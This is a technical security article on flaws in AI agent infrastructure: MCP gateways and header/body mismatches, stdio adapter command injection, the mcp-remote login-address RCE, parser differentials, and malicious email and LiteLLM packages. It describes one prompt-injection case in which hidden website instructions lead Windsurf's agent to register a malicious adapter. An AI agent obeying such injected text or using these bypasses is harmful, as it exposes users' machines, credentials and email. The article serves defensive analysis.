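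Two later flaws let people who already had the shared credential give themselves more permissions. In versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24, a client with the credential could present a new device key and request administrator scopes before anyone had approved the pairing, according to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026). The fix required pairing first. In March, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) described a similar problem in which the gateway kept whatever scopes a client declared on certain connections without a device key. OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) lists versions before 2026.3.12 as affected.

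Both of these flaws could give an outsider's client administrator rights, but under CVSS version 4 the first scored 5.3 and the second 9.4. The lower score is based on a limited effect on the gateway's data, and the higher one on complete loss of control over the gateway and connected systems. Which is more realistic depends on whether the owner had given the shared credential to people who were supposed to have limited access. If only the owner had it, a thief would usually have obtained full access anyway.

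### Separate authority for security settings

OpenClaw has separate permissions for using the agent and for changing its safeguards. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, a client needs `operator.write` to send messages, `operator.admin` to change the configuration, and `operator.approvals` to use the interface for approving commands. But the gateway treats anyone with the shared token as a trusted operator, and some of its web endpoints grant the full default set of scopes even if the client requests fewer.

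OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that a gateway has a single trust boundary, and that people who do not trust each other should use separate gateways. This design is reasonable for a personal assistant with one owner, but it depends on only the owner having the token.

Real separation would mean that changing security settings requires a second credential that the browser does not store, or a confirmation typed on the machine that runs the gateway. An attacker with the everyday token could then no longer switch off the prompts or the container. However, the owner could not change these settings from a phone while travelling.

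How much a second credential for settings would have helped depends on which safeguards were already on. Branquinho says his exploit sent the agent a message asking it to run the attacker's commands, without changing any settings. depthfirst wrote in February that OpenClaw asked the user before running dangerous commands by default, but the project's documentation now says that commands run on the host without approval prompts by default, and calls this intentional. On a gateway with that default, an attacker who can send the agent a message may not need to change the settings. A second credential also would not protect the owner's messages, because the everyday token has to give access to them.

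## Requests whose headers and body disagree at an MCP gateway

In the n8n and OpenClaw attacks, a server relied on a label that the sender had chosen. MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 adds several such labels to every request sent over HTTP and requires the server to check them.

Before the revision, every MCP request over HTTP went to the same address, and the method and tool name appeared only in the JSON body. A gateway had to parse the body to tell a request to list tools from a request to pay out money. Many load balancers, rate limiters and web application firewalls (which filter out suspicious requests) can't parse the body. SEP-2243, *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is a proposal that therefore has the client copy the method and tool name into HTTP headers, which such equipment already reads.

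The `Mcp-Method` header holds the method, and for a tool call `Mcp-Name` holds the name of the tool. The online shop's refund request keeps its JSON body, and the client sends these headers with it:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

An MCP server can also mark individual arguments in a tool's input schema, which requires the client to copy their values into headers whose names start with `Mcp-Param-`. The proposal's example is a database tool with a region argument. With the region in a header, a load balancer can route the request to a cluster in Oregon or Belgium without parsing the body.

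### One tool in the header, another in the body

Suppose the shop's gateway reads only headers. The agent that answers product questions is allowed to call `get_product` but not `refund_order`. An attacker who has this agent's token sends a request with `get_product` in the header and `refund_order` in the body. The gateway finds a permitted tool in the header and forwards the request. If the server ignores the header and runs the tool named in the body, it pays the refund.

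Posta's *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* works through the same attack on a test server with two tools. One harmlessly repeats a message, and the other prints the server's environment variables, where programs often keep secrets. Posta was writing for agentgateway, a gateway that reads request bodies, so he had a product to recommend. Agentgateway compared the header with the body and refused the request. He didn't show a server executing the request, so the demonstration establishes that the defence works but not that any particular server needs it.

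Posta also says that a prompt-injected agent could send such a request. Normally, though, the model chooses only the tool and its arguments, and the client software writes the HTTP request and copies the tool's name into the header. Injected text that changes the tool therefore changes the name in both the header and the body. To make them differ, the attacker has to write the HTTP request, either with a stolen token or through an agent that can run its own network commands and read its token.

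The proposal lists other uses for a mismatch. An attacker could put a less secure region in the header while the body operates on data from a high-security one, or use another tenant's ID to get around a rate limit. (A tenant is one customer of a service that several customers share.)

### The rule and its error number

Model Context Protocol requires any server that processes a request's body to compare it with the headers. If they disagree, the server must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error. The same rule applies to a gateway that processes the body, except that it may omit the `HeaderMismatch` error if it returns a suitable HTTP status. The protocol version in the header must also match the one in the body's metadata.

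The proposal originally numbered the error -32001. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the maintainers then left codes -32000 to -32019 to individual implementations, reserved -32020 to -32099 for the specification, and moved `HeaderMismatch` to -32020. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, found the old number still in the documentation of the C# software development kit (SDK) for MCP. The old number doesn't weaken the defence, since the server refuses the request either way. But a legitimate client that checks for the old number may not correct its headers and try again.

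### Encoded values and missing headers

A server sometimes has to decode a header value before comparing it with the body, because HTTP headers can safely carry only plain ASCII text. If a client copied a line break into a header, for example, an attacker could use it to insert a header of their own. The client therefore converts unsafe values to Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, and puts markers around the result.

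A gateway that applies rules to headers also has to decode them. Körbächer points out that a rule about the region "São Paulo" will never match if the gateway checks the encoded text. The gateway will then refuse a legitimate request if the rule permits only São Paulo, or let a forbidden request through if the rule blocks São Paulo.

An attacker can exploit this with ordinary names too. The proposal's test cases require servers to accept an encoded form of "Hello", even though "Hello" contains nothing unsafe. So an attacker could encode `refund_order` in the header and put the same name, unencoded, in the body. The server would decode the header, find that it matches the body and execute the request. A gateway with a list of forbidden tools would miss the request unless it decoded the name first. A list of permitted tools is safer because the gateway refuses any name it doesn't recognise.

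The proposal's text required lower-case markers, but one of its test cases required servers to accept upper-case ones. A gateway that followed the text would treat an upper-case marker as part of the value, while a server that followed the test case would decode it. The published specification by Model Context Protocol (2026) requires lower case. It also recommends that servers treat the whole numbers 42 and 42.0 as equal, so a gateway rule that searches for the exact text "42" can miss a value that the server accepts.

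Omitting a required header doesn't help an attacker if the server enforces the requirement. The server must reject a request without `Mcp-Method`, a tool call without `Mcp-Name`, or a request that has a marked argument in its body but no corresponding header. An honest client sometimes omits a header because its copy of the tool's schema is out of date. It should then fetch the current list of tools and resend the request.

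The argument headers also depend on the adapter, because it decides which arguments to mark. If an attacker compromised an adapter and removed the mark from its tenant argument, honest clients would stop sending that header, and the gateway's tenant rule would have nothing to match. Körbächer advises companies to review every mark as part of their security policy. A gateway can also refuse calls to the tool when the header its rule needs is missing.

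### Servers that do not apply the rule

The rule protects a header-only gateway only if the server behind it enforces the rule. Older MCP revisions don't require servers to compare the headers with the body. A current server that still supports old clients may treat a request without a version header as using the March 2025 revision, which had neither the routing headers nor the rule.

The specification therefore recommends, but does not require, that gateways applying policy to these headers check the version first and reject a request if the version is too old or missing. Körbächer urges operators to add the check immediately, and suggests that they either refuse older requests or send them to a gateway that reads the body. His own sample configuration, which he describes as illustrative, shows how easy it is to leave a gap. It checks the version on the route for European requests, but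 a request without a region header goes to a default route that doesn't check it.

Checking the version header isn't enough either, because the sender writes it. An attacker can claim to use the July 2026 revision when the server behind the gateway is older. If that server ignores the version header, it will execute the body without comparing it with the headers. The operator needs to know whether each server makes this comparison, and can test this by sending a harmless request with mismatched names and confirming that the server returns an error.

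On release day, the Model Context Protocol project announced that the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the revision, with Rust support in beta. That should help, since most developers won't write the code to compare headers with the body themselves. But operators still have to upgrade each server, and support for a revision doesn't prove that every server enforces all its rules. The proposal was marked final while its reference implementation section still read "to be provided".

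### A matching header is not permission

A matching header and body show only that the sender wrote the same value in both. For example, if several shops share one refund service, an agent from one shop could put another shop's ID in both places, and the request would pass the comparison. The service still has to check whether the agent may act for that shop.

Under the proposal, gateways and servers must not treat header values as trusted input for security decisions, and must check any tenant or region against the authenticated user's permissions. The values come from the tool call's arguments, which a malicious client or a misled model may have chosen. Yet the release announcement said gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". That advice is safe only if the gateway has authenticated the caller, the decision depends on the tool's name alone, and the server enforces the match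 between headers and body.

Rate limits can go wrong even when the server rejects requests whose headers and body disagree. Suppose an attacker sends many requests with another shop's ID in the header and their own in the body. The server refuses them all. But if the gateway counts requests before it forwards them, these count toward the other shop's limit, and the gateway may then block that shop's legitimate refunds. To prevent this, the gateway has to compare the tenant in the header with the one in the caller's token before it counts the request.

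GitHub's *GHSA-G53W-W6MJ-HRPP* (2026), an advisory from May, describes a more direct case, in which the Kuadrant project's MCP gateway skipped its token check for certain requests if a header contained the right shared value. By default that value was a fixed string in the source code. In some deployments the gateway derived it from an identifier that wasn't secret. Anyone who knew the value could bypass the check and choose where the gateway sent the request.

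### Whether the gateway should read the body

Header-only gateways use less memory and processing power because they don't hold each request in memory and parse its JSON. They still have to decrypt the traffic, since encryption covers the headers too. The greater benefit is that companies can use equipment they already own. According to the proposal, all major load balancers and nine of 11 popular rate-limiting products can work from headers.

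Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each tenant to ten database calls a minute and keep test machines out of one region. He writes that before the revision, most operators turned down such requests because their equipment couldn't apply the rules. If the realistic alternative is no rule, a header rule is a clear improvement, especially against honest clients that make too many calls.

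Header rules are much weaker for deciding who may do what. A refund limit of 100 euros depends on the amount, which is in the body. The adapter could mark the amount for copying into a header, but MCP allows this only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The shop would have to express 39.90 euros as 3,990 cents or as text. Posta adds that a header-only gateway can't remove forbidden tools from the list a server returns. An agent allowed to use two of 100 tools would see all 100 and keep trying ones it can't use.

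*The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, from Tigera, which also sells a gateway, proposes a compromise. The gateway refuses a request immediately if the header names a tool that no policy could allow, and reads the body before it allows a sensitive operation. The early refusal is safe because it never grants anything. But if the gateway uses the header to decide which operations are sensitive, an attacker can name a harmless tool in the header and avoid the body check, and the defence again depends on the server. The gateway should instead read the body of every request to a server that offers a sensitive tool.

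The Agentic AI Foundation explains in an article that reading a body of unlimited size can use up a gateway's memory, so many gateways stop reading at a set size. The policy check must then be able to distinguish a partial request from a complete one. JSON doesn't fix the order of fields, so a very long argument could push the tool's name past the limit. A gateway that can't read the whole request should refuse it.

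The same article describes CVE-2026-29791, a flaw in how agentgateway turned tool calls into ordinary web requests. The gateway didn't reliably keep each argument inside its intended field in the address, query string or headers, so it could write a faulty request even if it had understood the original correctly. Version 0.12.0 encodes the arguments that go into addresses and query strings, and prevents arguments from replacing protected headers.

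### When two programs read the same body differently

A gateway that reads the body can still approve something other than what the server executes if the two programs parse the JSON differently. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* confirms that the official Go SDK for MCP ignored case in field names before version 1.3.1. MCP requires exact names, so `method` and `Method` are different fields. A gateway that looks for `method` would find nothing in a message that contains only `Method`. If the gateway forwards messages it doesn't recognise, a server using the affected SDK would execute this one.

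The cause was Go's standard JSON parser, which matches names regardless of case. It also treats two unusual Unicode characters as the letters s and k, according to GitHub's *CVE-2026-27896*. OSV's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), published on 26 February, rates the flaw 7.0 (high).

The developers fixed the earlier flaw by switching to a different parser, which had a similar one. GitHub's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* explains that the new parser ignored invisible null characters at the end of a field name. If two names in a message differed only in those characters, the parser treated them as the same field and kept the last value. An attacker could therefore include a correctly named field for the gateway to read, followed by one with a null character added to its name, whose value the server would use instead. The TypeScript and Python SDKs would have rejected such a message. The advisory rates the flaw's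 severity at 8.2, but it describes these effects as possibilities and doesn't mention any attacks. Version 1.4.1 of the Go SDK fixed this second flaw.

The new headers give some protection against flaws like these, as long as the gateway and the server each compare the header with the value they will act on. If the gateway reads `get_product` in the body and the server reads `refund_order`, a single header can't match both, so one of them will refuse the request. This protects only the method, the tool name and any argument that has its own header, so a refund request with two different amounts could still get through if the amount has no header.

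Reading the body can make matters worse, as the Envoy AI Gateway shows. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (May 2026) reports that the gateway also handled letter case incorrectly, altering messages in a way that could bypass security controls in a system with several layers. For example, an earlier filter might ignore a field called `Name`, which the gateway then rewrites as `name`. A strict server would have rejected the original message but will execute the rewritten one.

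Such differences also occur outside JSON. *When the AI Gateway Becomes the Blast Radius*, a vendor's article, describes a flaw in Starlette, a Python library for building web services. The Host header normally names the website, but a malformed one could cause the access check to be applied to one path while the server used another. An attacker could then reach a protected function through what looked like a public address.

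### Refusing bad input or repairing it

Web software has long accepted slightly incorrect input and inferred what the sender probably meant. This is usually helpful for web pages, but it is dangerous in a control plane because the gateway and the server may interpret the same request differently.

If a gateway receives a refund request with two amounts, 40 and 4,000, it could choose 40 and forward the original message, but the server may use 4,000. The gateway could instead forward a new message that contains only 40, which is the idea behind canonical form. But 40 may not be the amount the sender intended or the one an earlier filter approved. Refusing the request avoids these problems. Some legitimate clients will fail until their developers fix them, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a system that moves money.

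MCP's rule leaves the repair to the client, which has the intended values and can correct its headers after a refusal. Servers still accept header names in any mix of upper and lower case, and ignore extra spaces around a header's value. This is fairly safe because the HTTP standard defines how to treat these differences, so a gateway and a server that follow it will reach the same result.

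## MCP connections that ran commands on the connecting machine

A gateway can check tool requests only once an adapter is available to receive them. Before that, somebody has to register the adapter, and the control plane has to start it or connect to it. Security researchers have found ways to run commands on the connecting machine at both steps.

Command injection is a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as an operating-system command. In some MCP products, the person registering an adapter could supply the command. In others, a malicious adapter sent a reply that the connecting program turned into a command.

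### Registration data that contains a command

An MCP client can reach a remote adapter over HTTP, or it can start a local adapter as a program on its own machine. It then exchanges messages with that program through the program's standard input and output, so this arrangement is called stdio. The client needs to know which program to start, and the adapter's registration therefore includes a command and its arguments. For the online shop's refund adapter, it might look like this:

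```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "refunds": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["refund_adapter.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

This starts Python and has it run the adapter's code, but the same two fields could start any other program. The security company Cantina traced both fields through the official Python and TypeScript SDKs and found that both SDKs pass the command directly to the function that creates a new process. The TypeScript SDK does this without a shell (a program, such as PowerShell, that interprets text as commands), so an attacker can't hide a second command inside an argument. This doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the original command.

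In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that many products let users do that. The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent whose users could configure their own local adapters. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any command entered in the configuration ran on the server even when no adapter started. The user got an error message only after the command had run.

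The order is hard to avoid, because the client can only check whether a program supports MCP by starting it and waiting for a response. A "test connection" button therefore can't replace validation, since the test itself runs the command.

### How outsiders reached the command field

The exposure depended on who could register an adapter. LangFlow, a tool for building agent workflows, required a session token for this but gave a token to any visitor who requested one, so any visitor could register an adapter with a command of their choice. OX Security found more than 915 LangFlow servers on the public internet.

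LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many language models, required a real login. Bisheng, another agent platform, also required one but let anyone create an account. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* points out that this made the login a small obstacle. GPT Researcher was vulnerable even on a user's own machine, because a malicious web page could reach it through the browser, much as web pages reached OpenClaw's local gateway.

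The servers of DocsGPT and Letta, two more agent platforms, accepted local adapters even though their web pages offered only remote ones. OX Security intercepted Letta's "test connection" request, changed the adapter type to stdio, added a command, and ran it on Letta's production servers. The server itself has to reject forbidden adapter types, even when the web page doesn't offer them.

Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, had a different weakness. Its agent could write to the file that lists the user's adapters, so a malicious website could give the agent hidden instructions to add an entry. Windsurf would then save the change and start the new "adapter" without asking for approval. In OX Security's technical account, the victim first visits the site and copies a prompt from it, so its term "zero-click attack" applies only to the steps after that. The other coding tools OX Security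 tested required at least one approval, although users could give it without knowing what the change would do.

The table follows OX Security's advisory as it stood on 1 August 2026, with the April announcement filling gaps about access.

| Product | CVE | Who could supply the command | Fix or affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Anyone able to open its interface, or a malicious web page | 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
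| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone able to open its interface | All versions affected |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone able to open its interface | 4.3.1 affected |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who created an account | Accounts conflict |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Anyone able to reach the server | All self-hosted versions affected |
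| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone able to reach its adapter settings | 0.3.1 affected |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | A logged-in user | Versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Anyone able to define a task | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Anyone able to add an adapter | Range unclear |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | The author of a page that its agent read | All versions affected |
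| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Anyone able to send a modified request | Hosted service fixed |
| LangFlow | None assigned | Anyone able to reach the server | All versions affected |
| Letta | None assigned | A logged-in user who modified a request | Hosted service fixed |

The April announcement lists Bisheng as patched, but the advisory still lists all Bisheng versions as affected, with an update promised. The announcement also gives Jaaz the same CVE number as Bisheng, apparently by mistake. For Flowise, the advisory gives the affected versions as ">3.1.0", which may be a mistake for versions before 3.1.0. Each product's own release notes are a better guide for operators.

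OX Security says it ran commands on six live platforms, which is strong evidence that the problem existed outside the laboratory. Its counts of more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are much weaker evidence. The announcement gives no method for the last figure, and the downloads would include projects whose developers hard-coded the command so that users can't change it.

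OX Security lists five similar vulnerabilities that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, in products including LibreChat, WeKnora and the code editor Cursor. These reports are better evidence of a widespread problem, because unconnected development teams had evidently made the same mistake.

### Whether the SDK or the product was at fault

Anthropic, which created MCP, told OX Security that this was expected behaviour. Its reason, quoted by ITPro, was that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That is true of a coding assistant that asks its user to approve a new adapter, but not of LangFlow, where a stranger could register the adapter without approval from anyone responsible for the server.

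According to OX Security, Anthropic's broader position was that the way stdio starts programs is a secure default and that developers are responsible for cleaning the input. Other makers of MCP software agreed. In replies quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain said that application developers must validate untrusted input, and FastMCP said that the specification called for starting a subprocess. The technology newsletter bdtechtalks says in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that their main argument is flexibility, since a universal standard shouldn't limit what developers can run.

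The maintainers had openly acknowledged the risk. Cantina cites notes from their meeting on 31 March 2026, two weeks before the disclosure, which read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the SDK does not try to protect the client and a local adapter from each other, because a malicious adapter can already run any code once the client has started it.

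OX Security's researchers replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix the same problem. Their technical account describes two suggestions they made to Anthropic. Developers could register the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or the SDK could require a setting with an alarming name before running an arbitrary command.

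The evidence supports Anthropic's view that the vulnerability was in products that used the SDK. The SDK function is meant to start local programs, and it became dangerous when a product connected it to a form that strangers could fill in. A product that hard-codes the command uses the same SDK without this exposure, so OX Security's description of a single flaw in the protocol is misleading.

But the researchers were right that documentation had not prevented the mistake. A safer default is worth having when this many teams connect the same function to user input. For example, the SDK could accept only the name of an adapter the developer had already registered, and offer raw commands through a separate function that reviewers could search for.

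That still wouldn't protect every downstream product instantly, as OX Security claims its proposals would. The SDK can't ship with a list of the adapters each company has approved. If it required each developer to supply one, existing products would stop working until someone wrote the list, and a careless developer could fill it from the same web form. The alarming setting would help a reviewer find risky code but wouldn't make it safe.

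### What changed after the report

Anthropic updated its security policy to recommend caution with MCP adapters, especially stdio ones, ITPro reports. Anthropic did not agree to restrict the commands. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's policy still stated that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and left isolation to whoever deploys it. However, the project's security group page lists stdio process isolation among the matters the group shares with the group working on transports.

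Model Context Protocol's guidance now requires client programs that install local adapters with one click to show the full command without shortening it, warn that it will run code on the user's machine, and wait for approval. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) had proposed the consent requirement the previous July, so it was not a concession to OX Security.

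Consent protects the machine only if the person who gives it is entitled to run programs there. This is usually true on a user's laptop, but on a shared LangFlow server, an attacker could approve their own command in the consent dialog. Shared servers need an authorization check instead, and permission to register a local adapter should be as hard to get as permission to log in to the machine and run commands.

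### Lists of permitted programs

Flowise and Upsonic had recognized the danger before OX Security contacted them, and both allowed only certain programs in the command field. One of these was `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. Flowise also stripped out special characters. OX Security still got past Flowise's filter in one step, because `npx` was allowed and has an option that runs any command passed in its arguments.

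Blocking that option would not have solved the problem, because `npx` normally fetches and runs packages, and an attacker can publish one. Python likewise runs whatever code it receives. A filter would have to account for every argument of every permitted program, and a new release of any of them could add another way around it.

Cantina recommends a catalogue of approved adapters. The user sends only an identifier, such as `refunds`, and the control plane looks up the complete command. Validation only requires checking that the identifier is in the catalogue, and no part of the user's input reaches the command. The DocsGPT and Letta attacks would also have failed, because the server would not have needed to accept a command field.

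The catalogue removes some of the flexibility that MCP's maintainers wanted to keep. Users have to wait for an administrator to approve each new adapter. The administrator also has to pin each package to a specific version, because a command that always fetches the latest release will run whatever the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, releases next.

### A login address that ran a program

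In the second route, the user registers an ordinary command, and the attack comes from the server it connects to. The best-known case is CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote, a small program for AI applications that could only use local adapters. The application starts mcp-remote as if it were a local adapter, and mcp-remote forwards the messages to a remote adapter over HTTP.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6 and lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. The maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. JFrog calls the program widely used, and BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI systems to compromise* puts its downloads at more than 437,000. One person or automated system can download a package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

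Suppose a developer at the online shop gives mcp-remote the address of a remote adapter that tracks parcels. When mcp-remote connects, the adapter's server responds that the user must log in first. Under OAuth, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons, mcp-remote then requests the login page's address. The server returns JSON that includes the address in a field called `authorization_endpoint`, and mcp-remote opens that address for the user.

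A malicious server could put something else in that field. MCP's TypeScript SDK, which mcp-remote used, required the value to be in URL format, but a URL that starts with `file:` refers to a file, which may be a program. JFrog's researchers first used such a URL to open the calculator on a Windows machine, a common harmless way to demonstrate this kind of flaw.

JFrog's researchers got full control on Windows through the way mcp-remote opened addresses. It used a popular library called `open`, which wrote the address into a PowerShell command. PowerShell evaluates certain expressions inside text before using it, so an expression in the address ran as code. The SDK's URL handling altered spaces and some other characters, which at first limited the commands, but the researchers found a form of address that avoided this. On macOS and Linux, the library didn't start a shell, and JFrog could run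 programs with only limited control over their arguments.

The developer in this example would have been compromised without logging in and before the agent had called a tool, so a gateway that checks tool requests would have had nothing to check. The dangerous input was a response, which mcp-remote trusted because it answered mcp-remote's own request. Replies from an adapter need to be validated as strictly as requests from a stranger, including replies that arrive before the adapter offers any tools.

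JFrog advises users to upgrade, and to connect only to trusted servers over HTTPS. Only the upgrade removes the flaw. HTTPS prevents an attacker on the same local network from replacing a legitimate server's reply with a malicious one, but it gives no protection if the server itself is malicious. Trusting the operator does not help after someone else has taken over the operator's server.

MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) recorded no known exploitation of the vulnerability on the day of disclosure, 9 July 2025. That was too early to show whether attackers would use it.

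### Checking the address and avoiding the shell

Other programs had the same flaw, and their fixes show which defences work. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which checked that a login address began with `http://` or `https://`. On Windows it then passed the address to a shell, which treated part of a valid web address as a second command. A later version used PowerShell instead and was still vulnerable. Anthropic then fixed the flaw by switching to a Windows function that opens an address without a shell.

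Checking the scheme, the part of the address before the colon, was therefore not enough, and neither is avoiding the shell. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that the standard functions for opening an address usually accept many schemes, including those for local files and shared network folders. A program can call such a function without any injection and still launch a file the attacker chose. Obsidian Security found this weakness in VS Code and Windsurf. The operating system often asks the user for confirmation first, but some file types on macOS run without confirmation.

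A client needs both defences, and the Model Context Protocol now requires them. Clients must accept only web addresses for login, with unencrypted ones allowed only on the local machine during development, and must not open any address through a shell. The guidance also recommends listing permitted schemes rather than banned ones. A short list of permitted values works well here because a login page needs only a web scheme, whereas an adapter may need any of thousands of commands.

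Google instead kept PowerShell in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, and changed how the program escaped quotation marks so that PowerShell would treat the address as plain text. Veria Labs judged that this worked but was not very robust. Escaping depends on anticipating every character that the shell treats specially, which isn't necessary if the program never starts a shell.

The same article lends some support to OX Security's argument for fixing things in the SDK. Anthropic changed the TypeScript SDK to reject dangerous schemes such as `javascript:`, which runs code in a web page, and this protected several products at once. But the SDK could ban `javascript:` without breaking anything, because no legitimate server needs such an address for its login page. Banning the command `python`, which can run an attacker's code, would also block adapters that normally start with it.

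MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing adapters, shows how the two routes can combine. Its web page sends requests to a helper program on the same machine, which starts local adapters and accepts only requests that carry a secret token. Veria Labs built a malicious server whose `javascript:` login address ran the attacker's code inside Inspector's page. The code read the token from the page's address and asked the helper to start a program through stdio. Authentication worked as intended, because the request came from Inspector's page with the correct token. Model Context Protocol says that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable" but warns about designs like this one, in which a separate helper starts programs for a web page.

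Even a valid web address can be dangerous if the client fetches it automatically. The security blogger felixbillieres describes how MCP's Python SDK took an address from a server's reply and requested it before checking that the address belonged to that server. A malicious adapter could use this to make a control plane send requests to machines inside the company's network that the adapter couldn't reach itself. Checking the address's scheme wouldn't prevent this, because internal services also use `http` and `https`.

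The client has to check where the address leads. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends refusing addresses in private network ranges and applying the same check to every redirect. A name can also resolve to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one when the client connects a moment later. The guidance therefore suggests that control planes on servers send these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. The proxy still blocks them if the client's own check is faulty.

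### Isolating the process

If a command runs, the damage depends on what its process can access. Cantina notes that a local adapter normally runs with the privileges of the program that started it. These may include access to source code, cloud credentials and logged-in browser sessions on a developer's computer, or to the credential store on a control plane.

A container or a separate operating-system account can limit what an attacker's command can reach. The shop could run its refund adapter in a container that holds only the adapter's code and a refund credential, and can connect only to the payment service. An attacker who ran a command there could still issue refunds, but could not read the shop's email password or change the gateway's policy.

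Some companies rejected OX Security's reports because the commands ran inside such containers. OX Security concedes that this can stop an attacker from reaching other users' data, but says the attacker could still mine cryptocurrency or use the machine to disguise other attacks. Both sides are right. For the six live platforms, running a command on a company's server proves that the input check failed, but it doesn't show how much customer data an attacker could have reached, which depends on the isolation around that process.

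Isolation also has to keep the launched command away from the control plane's stored credentials. If the control plane starts the command itself, putting the whole control plane in one container protects the rest of the machine but leaves the credentials within the attacker's reach. A separate process with no access to the credentials should launch the command instead.

In the mcp-remote attack, mcp-remote itself needed isolating, because the command ran on the user's machine. A container around the remote adapter would not have helped, since the attacker controlled that adapter. Isolation can't completely cut mcp-remote off from the desktop, because it has to open a login page in the user's browser, but it could pass the address to a small helper that only opens web pages. A compromised mcp-remote then couldn't use the helper to launch other programs.

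## Three ways adapters were compromised at their source

A catalogue of approved adapters keeps strangers from registering their own, but it doesn't protect against an approved adapter that later becomes malicious. There are public cases of this happening in three ways: the publisher added harmful code, someone stole the publisher's credentials, or someone took over the servers that ran the adapter.

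### An email adapter with a hidden recipient

Companies use the Postmark service to send email from their software. In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, let AI agents send email through Postmark. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that the package's publisher had copied the code from Postmark's GitHub repository and released it under the same name.

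The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, had one new line of code that added the publisher's address to the BCC field of every email. Mail services deliver a copy to any address in that field without showing it to the other recipients.

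Suppose the online shop's support agent used this adapter to tell a customer that a refund was on its way. The agent's request would contain the customer's address, a subject and some text. The gateway would accept it because the format was valid, the token was genuine and the agent was permitted to write to this customer. The adapter would then send Postmark its own request with the extra recipient, and Postmark would accept it because it came with the shop's credential. The adapter would report success, and the control plane would log one permitted email to one customer.

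The gateway finished all its checks before the harmful line ran. A person reviewing the draft would also have seen only the customer's address. The tool's name, description and input schema didn't need to change, so a gateway that compares hashes of tool descriptions would not have detected the change. The extra recipient was visible in the email logs, which Koi advises users to search. A control plane could routinely check for extra recipients by comparing Postmark's delivery records with its own log, as long as it doesn't fetch those records through the adapter.

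Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, eight days after the malicious version was released. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed the next day. The publisher didn't answer when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but existing ones kept working and copying emails.

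It is uncertain how many organisations were affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that 300 organisations were sending the publisher between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. This assumes that one download in five was in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, barely more than one week at Koi's rate, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a tool that teams had come to depend on. Koi also sells a product that screens packages. The hidden recipient is well documented, but Koi's estimate of the harm is a guess and doesn't identify any organisation whose email was copied.

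### A library that could read the gateway's secrets

LiteLLM, described earlier as a gateway to many language models, is also a Python library that developers build into their own programs. It translates requests in a common format into calls to different model providers, much as an adapter does for a payment service.

When a Python program loads a library, the library's code runs inside the program's process. The operating system gives memory, environment variables and file permissions to the process as a whole, so the library can use all of them. If the shop's gateway loaded a library to send email, that library could also read the payment credential, the policy files and the tokens of connected agents. It could then call the payment service without going through the gateway.

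On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Datadog Security Labs stresses that this was an attack on the real project, not a lookalike package. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, which works as a gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package could be enough to run the malicious code (FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*).

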